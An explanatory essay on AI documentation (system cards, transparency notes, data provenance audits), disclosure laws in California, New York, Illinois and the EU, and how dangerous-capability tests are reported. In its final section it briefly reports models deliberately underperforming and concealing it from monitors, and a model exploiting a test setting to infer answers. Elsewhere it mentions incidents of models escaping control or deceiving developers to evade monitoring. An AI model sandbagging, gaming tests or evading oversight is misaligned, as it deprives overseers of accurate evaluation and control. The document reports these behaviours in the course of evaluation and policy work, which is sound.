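# System cards, transparency notes and dataset provenance audits for foundation models

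## What the three kinds of document are

System cards, transparency notes and dataset provenance audits are documents about foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data, typically text and images from a large part of the web, and that many companies build products on. When a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model, its safeguards, and the tests the company ran before release and their results. A cloud provider that sells access to a model writes a transparency note to explain to customers how the service works, what it is suited to and where it fails. A provenance audit is an investigation, mostly by outside researchers, of where training data came from, what terms it came with and what it contains.

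These documents cover different parts of what a user sees as one thing, so it helps to separate the parts first.

### One chatbot, taken apart

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about accounts and cards. The bank didn't train the model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. OpenAI (say) set the weights during training, and a computer uses them to turn one piece of text into the next. The bank's software puts written instructions in front of every customer's message, telling the model to answer only questions about the bank's products and give no investment advice. Filters screen what customers type and what the model produces, while monitoring software keeps logs and flags abuse. The product includes all of this, along with a login page, a link to account records and a button for reaching a person.

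The weights are the model, the whole assembly is the system, and the bank is the deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on someone else's model. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Its example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became useful to most people only inside ChatGPT. The distinction matters for testing because the same weights can behave quite differently behind different instructions and filters. A test result for the bare model may therefore not hold for the bank's chatbot, or a result for the chatbot for the bare model.

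No single company sees everything, either. If the bank buys access through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it gets OpenAI's model already combined with Microsoft's own filters and abuse-detection models. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, Microsoft knows what its filters block, and only the bank knows its instructions and its customers. A company can also hold several of these roles at once. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) sorts the company's technology into models, platform services and applications, and describes new internal rules with one chapter for its work as a developer and another for its work as a deployer.

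### From datasheets to model cards

The practice of writing such documents began with datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its model from electronics, where a manufacturer supplies even a simple capacitor with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard equivalent. The paper sets out questions for a dataset's makers, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Some questions are simple, such as how many items the dataset holds. Others are awkward for anyone who has copied material from the web, such as whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw that consent.

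What companies were willing to write down shaped the form from early on. Gebru and colleagues spent about a year trying their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with requests for facts from which a reader could work out the answer.

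A datasheet is a statement by a dataset's makers, who write it by hand because the writing is supposed to make them think. Gebru and colleagues did not design it to track provenance, nor did they offer it as proof of what a dataset contains. They also noted that people assemble many datasets from other sources, often by scraping websites, with no way of asking anyone's consent. Datasets for foundation models are usually assembled this way.

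Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, carried the idea from data to trained models. Most of them worked at Google, Gebru among them, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, which is why many writers give it the later year. They proposed a record of one or two pages for each model, in nine sections:

1. **Model details**: who developed the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
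2. **Intended use**: the uses and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. **Factors**: the groups of people, the instruments (a type of camera, for example) and the environments (such as poor light) that may change performance.
4. **Metrics**: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the uncertainty in the figures.
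5. **Evaluation data**: the datasets behind the test results, why the developers chose them, and how they prepared them.
6. **Training data**: ideally the same detail as for the evaluation data, or at least the distribution over groups where the developers cannot share more.
7. **Quantitative analyses**: the results, for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
8. **Ethical considerations**: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developers did to reduce them.
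9. **Caveats and recommendations**: whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data.

The seventh section is the most important part of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to use it to break results down by group, because one overall score can hide a failure that affects only a few people. Their first example was a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more of the real smiles of men as a whole. Their other example was a classifier of toxic comments from Jigsaw, a Google sister company. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did considerably better. A card for the first version would have misled users of the fifth, so Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers need to update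 the card with every release.

The form suits both examples because each has one narrow task. It suits the bank's chatbot less well. The developer of a foundation model cannot list every intended use, since thousands of deployers will invent their own, and the errors that matter are harder to count than missed smiles. The training-data section was weak from the start. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that developers might be unable to fill it in, and the card for the toxicity classifier describes its training data as proprietary and gives only a short account of the sources.

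### Notes for customers and cards for systems

Microsoft writes transparency notes for customers who build its AI services into their own systems. Its *Transparency Note* (March 2019) on Face API, an Azure service for recognising faces, is among the earliest. Microsoft describes the service as a "building block" and gives no general accuracy figure because, it says, accuracy depends on the customer's cameras, lighting, settings and staff. It addresses the customer as the "system owner", the person who makes those choices. In a later note, on its tools for testing AI safety, Microsoft again explains the choices system owners can make and suggests that they share the note with people their system will affect. In its first annual report on responsible AI, in 2024, Microsoft counted 33 notes since 2019.

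The term "system card" has two origins. One is Meta, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit with formalising the idea under the heading of system-level transparency. Meta argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a document about the model alone will miss some of it. Its cards, which began to appear in 2022, mostly explain the ranking systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 of these cards, which are written for general users and describe the signals each system relies on and the controls users have.

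OpenAI used the name "system card" for a different kind of document. It published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another with GPT-4 in March 2023. Both set out the risks OpenAI had looked for and the measures it had taken against them. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI's later cards also cover third-party evaluations by organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's cards follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards a more dangerous model requires. In discussions of foundation models, "system card" now usually means a document like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which addresses whether a model was safe enough to release, rather than one like Meta's, which explains why a video appeared in a feed.

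### Audits of the data

None of these formats let anyone outside the company check the data. Researchers had examined individual datasets before, but in 2023 they began auditing them on a large scale. The best-known audits are by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers.

These researchers try to recover a dataset's lineage, the chain from the original sources through each copy, merger and relicensing to the dataset in use. For example, a collection of questions and answers might start on a web forum. A university group copies it for research, someone else translates it and merges it with four other collections, and a third person uploads the result to a hosting site under a licence that the forum's users never granted. A company that wants to train the bank's model on it sees only the last licence. Other auditors search the dataset's content instead, looking for private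 information, illegal images or the answers to benchmark tests.

A dataset's makers could save auditors much of this work by keeping provenance records as the data moves. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe records with timestamps and cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file), but report that the technical standards for them are still incomplete. Without such records, the auditor has to reconstruct the history from web pages, papers and licence files.

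### Why the labels mislead

A document's title does not always show which kind it is. Google's "model cards" for its Gemini models cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic put in system cards, including reports on safety tests, and have little in common with the two-page record that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. When Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) studied Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, the site applied the label "Model Card" to whatever description a developer had uploaded. Nobody checked the content or structure, so a card could cover all nine sections or none. IBM's "fact sheets" cover the whole system around a model, as *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out.

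Microsoft has been changing what it calls these documents. Microsoft (2026) retired its transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on 17 February and moved the text to an "application card". It published 20 application and platform cards between January and the release of its 2026 report. Yet the page for people who use Copilot privately, dated 18 August (Microsoft, 2026), was still titled "Transparency Note".

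Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat Microsoft's Copilot transparency notes as system cards, although Microsoft doesn't call them that. This is reasonable because Copilot is a finished product whose safeguards Microsoft controls, but it doesn't work for notes like the one on Face API, where Microsoft left customers to measure the accuracy of the final system. Classifying a document by what it covers, who wrote it and what evidence it contains is safer than relying on its title.

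| | System card | Transparency note | Provenance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object described** | A model together with its safeguards at release | A service or application that customers use or build on | One or more datasets, their lineage or their content |
| **Author** | The model's developer | The provider of the service, which may not have trained the model | Usually outside researchers |
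| **Intended reader** | Deployers, researchers and governments | Customers, and the people whom their systems affect | Developers choosing data, rights holders and regulators |
| **Kind of evidence** | The developer's test results, sometimes with third-party evaluations | Explanations of how the service works, its limits, and advice on settings | Source pages, licences and papers, or searches of the data itself |
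| **Decision it should inform** | Whether to release or adopt the model, and with which safeguards | Whether the service suits a given use, and how to set it up and supervise it | Whether to train on the data, on what terms, and what to remove |

Authorship is the row with the widest consequences. System cards and transparency notes come from the companies that sell the products described, which have information nobody else has and a commercial interest in how the products look. In their original proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, and they recommended third-party audits as one complement. Gebru and colleagues noted that an honest datasheet can also expose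 its makers to legal risk. Some disclosures have since become legal duties, which limits what a company can leave out, but the company is still the author.

An outside auditor usually has no product to sell, but has much less access than the developer. Researchers can trace a published dataset but can do little with one that a developer keeps private. The line between insiders and outsiders is also less sharp than the table suggests, since a system card may include a third-party evaluation and a company can audit its own data. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote two of the bank's three documents, and the outsiders who wrote the third may never have seen the training data for the model in the bank's chatbot.

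## Working out which disclosures are required

Developers wrote the first system cards voluntarily. Since 2025, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made some of the contents of these documents legally required. Each law specifies what information a developer must disclose, to whom (the public, a government office or customers) and by when, but none requires a document called a "system card" or a "transparency note". A developer can work out most of what it must disclose from how much computing its model took to train, how much the company earns, where its customers are, and whether it has released the model yet.

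### California's SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on the most powerful models. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as a much narrower bill that uses transparency to hold developers to account. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

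The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains such a model with investors' money can therefore be a frontier developer without being a large one.

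Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

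A company could fit all of this on one web page without mentioning any tests. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. A developer can comply by putting this material in a system card or model card, so the card is now the usual place to look for it.

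SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, covering only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The breakdown of errors by group that Mitchell and colleagues put at the centre of the model card doesn't appear in SB 53.

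A large developer must also publish the safety framework itself. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company sets its own thresholds, but it violates the law if it breaks its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

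Some reports go only to the state. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries matter because a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, since "deploy" means giving a model to third parties. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a public-records request.

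SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A large developer that fails to publish, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its required page of basic facts.

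New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act dates from late 2025 and Illinois' SB 315 from mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois requires independent audits, which neither of the other states does, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois' law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, although the firm presents this as an advance on California.

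### California's AB 2013

A second Californian law covers training data, and it reaches many more companies because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system released since 1 January 2022 that is publicly available to Californians, free or paid. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, which reproduces the provision, developers had to post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve items:

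1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. the types of data points, including any labels
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
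8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. any cleaning or other processing by the developer, and its purpose
10. the period over which people collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

Several of these are questions that Gebru and colleagues wrote for datasheets, though some now need only a yes or no answer. Consent is missing, although their datasheet included direct questions about it.

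Under this law, "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, as Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* explains. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what the system does, so the bank with the chatbot might owe its own notice if it retrained the model heavily on its own records. Systems whose only purpose is security, aircraft operation or national defence are exempt. AB 2013 has no penalty clause. The Attorney General has to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out. His office also relied on that statute, along with public nuisance, when it sued OpenAI over the escape of its models during testing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

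### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the same information among more readers. Its term for a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model", and the "provider" is the company that places one on the European market. Article 53 requires providers to produce three kinds of document.

The technical documentation is the most detailed of the three disclosures. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods, the origin and selection of its data, the computing power used for training, and the known or estimated energy use. The provider keeps it up to date and gives it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second disclosure is a set of documents that tells deployers what the model can and can't do and how to integrate it. It is the legal requirement closest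 to a transparency note. The third is a public summary of the training content.

The Commission published an official template for that summary in July 2025. Its three sections cover general information, data sources and processing. The provider describes its use of public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It must list the most heavily scraped domain names, in most cases the top 10 per cent by volume of content. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content. Some answers are deliberately coarse. The template's middle range for the amount of text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so two providers could tick the same box even if one had used thousands of times as much text as the other.

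In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and does not depend on revenue.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as being for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. Under the safety and security chapter, providers of systemic-risk models write a framework much like California's and a Model Report on each model's tests, risks and safeguards. The AI Office gets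 the full versions, and signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

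### A worked case

Suppose Larkspur, an invented company in San Francisco, has trained a chatbot model with 3×10^26 operations. It will release the model on 1 March 2027 to customers in California and the EU. It earned $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, and it has signed the whole Code of Practice.

The model's training compute is three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. Larkspur became a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year.

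| Document | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | | |
| Safety framework | Public | From 1 January 2027; yearly review; changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report, with risk summaries | Public | By release on 1 March 2027 |
| Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Public | Before release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on Larkspur's own reasonable schedule |
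| Critical incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Notice of whistleblower rights | Staff who manage critical safety risks | On permanent display, or yearly in writing |
| **European Union** | | |
| Notification of systemic risk | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations |
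| Safety and security framework | AI Office | Within five business days of adopting it, which must happen before release |
| Model Report | AI Office | By release, with a short extension possible |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | Ready by release; on request |
| Documentation for integration | Deployers | By release; answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
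| Summary of training content | Public | By release; updates if training continues on new data |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The notification comes first, and it's easy to miss. Larkspur would have known the size of its training run before the run ended, so the deadline probably passed in 2026, months before there was anything to release. As an American company, Larkspur must also appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before the release.

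Only four of the thirteen documents are public. Larkspur can put the transparency report inside its system card, but it can't use the same training-data document in the EU and California without adding to it. The EU template requires domain names, which California doesn't require, and California requires the dates when Larkspur first used each dataset. If Larkspur had earned $400 million again in 2026, it would not have had to produce the public framework, the risk summaries or the quarterly reports in California, but the documents required in Europe would have stayed the same. Larkspur could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and in Europe up to 3 per cent of turnover ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is more.

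### The dispute over trade secrets

The main legal challenge to these disclosures comes from xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. On 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline, it sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing AB 2013.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes care to keep from them. xAI argues that its choice of datasets and its methods for cleaning them are trade secrets. Anyone can rent the same computers and read the same research papers, so data is one of the few things that set one developer's model apart. Publication would permanently destroy the secret. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can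 be such property. xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and the Fourteenth by using terms too vague to obey, such as "high-level summary".

The property claim depends partly on timing. In *Monsanto*, the company had a strong claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but a weak one for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before Newsom signed it in September 2024. Developers of systems released before the signing had no warning, but the claim is much harder to make for systems built since.

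Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, as PPC Land reported in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But according to Mondaq, xAI had offered what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown how its data differed from its competitors'. He ruled only that xAI was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so it can still present better evidence. In its appeal in May, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

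Bonta answers the free speech objection by arguing that AB 2013 requires facts that help consumers choose between products, which makes the disclosures "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). American courts give governments more room to require factual statements about a product than to require statements of opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, sided with California on this point. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them.

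The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and brought up their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and California can enforce the law in the meantime.

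Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their own disclosures without going to court. This is good evidence that a developer can comply without giving away its secrets, but it may also mean that a compliant summary can reveal very little. If the law requires less detail, xAI's objection is weaker, but the disclosures are also less informative. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings. A disclosure under AB 2013 may give her a source name and date range to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

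SB 53 deals with secrecy by allowing redactions, which AB 2013 does not. The EU mainly restricts access, so officials with a duty of confidentiality can see the technical documentation and everyone else gets the summary. This protects the developer better than full publication would, and still lets somebody outside the company check the details. It helps the illustrator less, because she depends on an official to ask the question she would have asked.

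### From statute to practice

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, supports mandated transparency. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches a similar view but puts more weight on checking. It describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. Companies know most about the risks, so the law trusts them to design their own practices and disclose what they find, and it gives public bodies a role in verifying the claims. Several contributors to the paper have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

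Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three choices that the statute leaves open and California still has to make: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for the ten framework topics. Singer and colleagues also urge California to build its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

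The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts on its own only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer has to report it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A plan from California's Government Operations Agency in late 2026 would make companies report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. State-licensed evaluators would pass their findings to the government without redactions. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but stresses that these are recommendations, and that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

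Congress could still override some of this. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the present patchwork in place, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services designates that rule, which it can do if the rule is at least as strict.

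## Reporting dangerous-capability tests in a system card

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a score in a system card means little by itself. If a model scores 56 per cent on a set of virology questions, the reader needs to know what harm the developer was worried about, how well virologists do on the same questions, and what the company had said it would do if a model outscored them.

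### From threat model to release

A full account has eight steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, covers all eight for biology.

| Step | OpenAI's account of Astra and biology | What the reader loses if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | A novice uses the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. | Any way to tell whether the tests bear on the harm |
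| **Capability threshold** | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help. | Assurance that the company didn't decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results |
| **Choice of test** | Four question sets on troubleshooting and practical know-how in the laboratory. | The difference between textbook knowledge and the skill in the threat model |
| **Elicitation** | Various prompts and supporting software, with an adjustment for refusals. | The difference between a weak model and a weak attempt to test it |
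| **Result** | A score on each set, with and without the adjustment. | Everything except the company's conclusion |
| **Comparison** | Astra beat OpenAI's mark on three sets out of four. | The meaning of the score |
| **Safeguards** | Refusal training, monitors that block answers, account bans, and wider access for vetted researchers. | Whether the response fits the danger |
| **Release decision** | An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. | Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what grounds |

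OpenAI's High capability threshold describes what a novice could do with the model's help, rather than setting a test score. To compare scores with it, OpenAI uses numbers it calls indicative thresholds, most of which come from testing experts. On the virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22 per cent, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31 per cent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 56 per cent. On questions about published laboratory protocols, the indicative threshold was 54 per cent and Astra scored 41 per cent.

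OpenAI classed Astra as High as a precaution, and these results support little more than that. None of the four tests involved a novice. One of the marks comes from just 12 experts, so the best two or three largely determined it. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

Elicitation can decide a test's outcome. One of the four sets has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down, with a mark of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused or only partly answered more than a quarter of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately high estimate of 90 per cent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra, drops refused questions instead, which would give a score of about 86 per cent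 (38 correct out of 44). Both adjustments put Astra over the mark, so a card with only the raw score would have shown the opposite result.

Testers can also avoid refusals by using a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. OpenAI did this for its most dangerous biology threshold, testing a "helpful-only" version of Astra. It still describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal greater capability. The model could also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so and conceal it, the company's monitors usually missed it. A card should therefore give the tools, time and number of attempts behind each result, especially when the model failed.

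### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are inexpensive, and testers can put the same questions to experts and to every new model. They measure knowledge but don't show that anybody could act on the answers, and a model may have seen the questions during training. A badly built test can also give away part of the answer. OpenAI is retiring a set on protein binding partly because some early versions of Astra used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct options each problem had.

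In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools and works alone, and a program usually checks the outcome. This suits cybersecurity, where the harmful act would take place on a computer anyway. But agent tasks have their own contamination problem. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI found that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score.

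Agent tasks cover only part of the work in biology. SecureBio asked a helpful-only version of Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rebuilding these models is scientific work, but all of it happens on a computer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model without a fixed script. They can follow up odd answers and judge whether a plan would work outside the test. On one of SecureBio's tests, Astra gave the first answer to earn full credit, but SecureBio's expert reviewers then raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, which left its practical value uncertain. An automatic score alone would have looked more alarming. However, red-teaming depends on who the experts are and how long they have, so another team can't easily repeat it, and a failure to find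 anything is hard to interpret.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing participants who have the model with others who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers combine them with the other methods. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons alongside expert red-teaming and several question sets. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 provided the level of uplift its policy treated as dangerous, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

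The largest trial in a real laboratory gave a less worrying result than the question sets would suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone for a series of tasks based on laboratory work with viruses. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

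Those percentages represent four people and five people, too few to show that the models made no difference. A rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish how Astra would affect a novice's performance.

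Even so, it shows why nobody should read a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. A test question includes a full description of the problem, whereas a novice at a lab bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, recognise a bad suggestion and carry out a good one by hand. If OpenAI is right that these practical skills are a main obstacle, a laboratory trial measures that obstacle more directly than any question set can.

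### What ten attempts can establish

Long agent tasks cost a lot to run, so testers often make only a few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "ranges", closed practice networks where a model tries to carry out a whole cyberattack. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports results for one range. In an April test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. In later testing, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three.

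Suppose a model has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt, and that the attempts don't affect one another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. An exact 95 per cent interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the observed result too surprising. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the value at which three *or more* successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 7 per cent. The upper end is the value at which three *or fewer* would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, about 65 per cent. The same calculation for six in ten gives about 26 to 88 per cent.

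The two intervals overlap between 26 and 65 per cent. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, so it's better to test the gap directly. The two Mythos checkpoints had nine successes in twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these attempts can't establish that. They also can't establish R&D World's reading that it "reopens" a gap with GPT-5.5, because the counts in that comparison are also six and three.

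If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 attempts per checkpoint, the intervals would shrink to about 21 to 40 per cent and 50 to 70 per cent.

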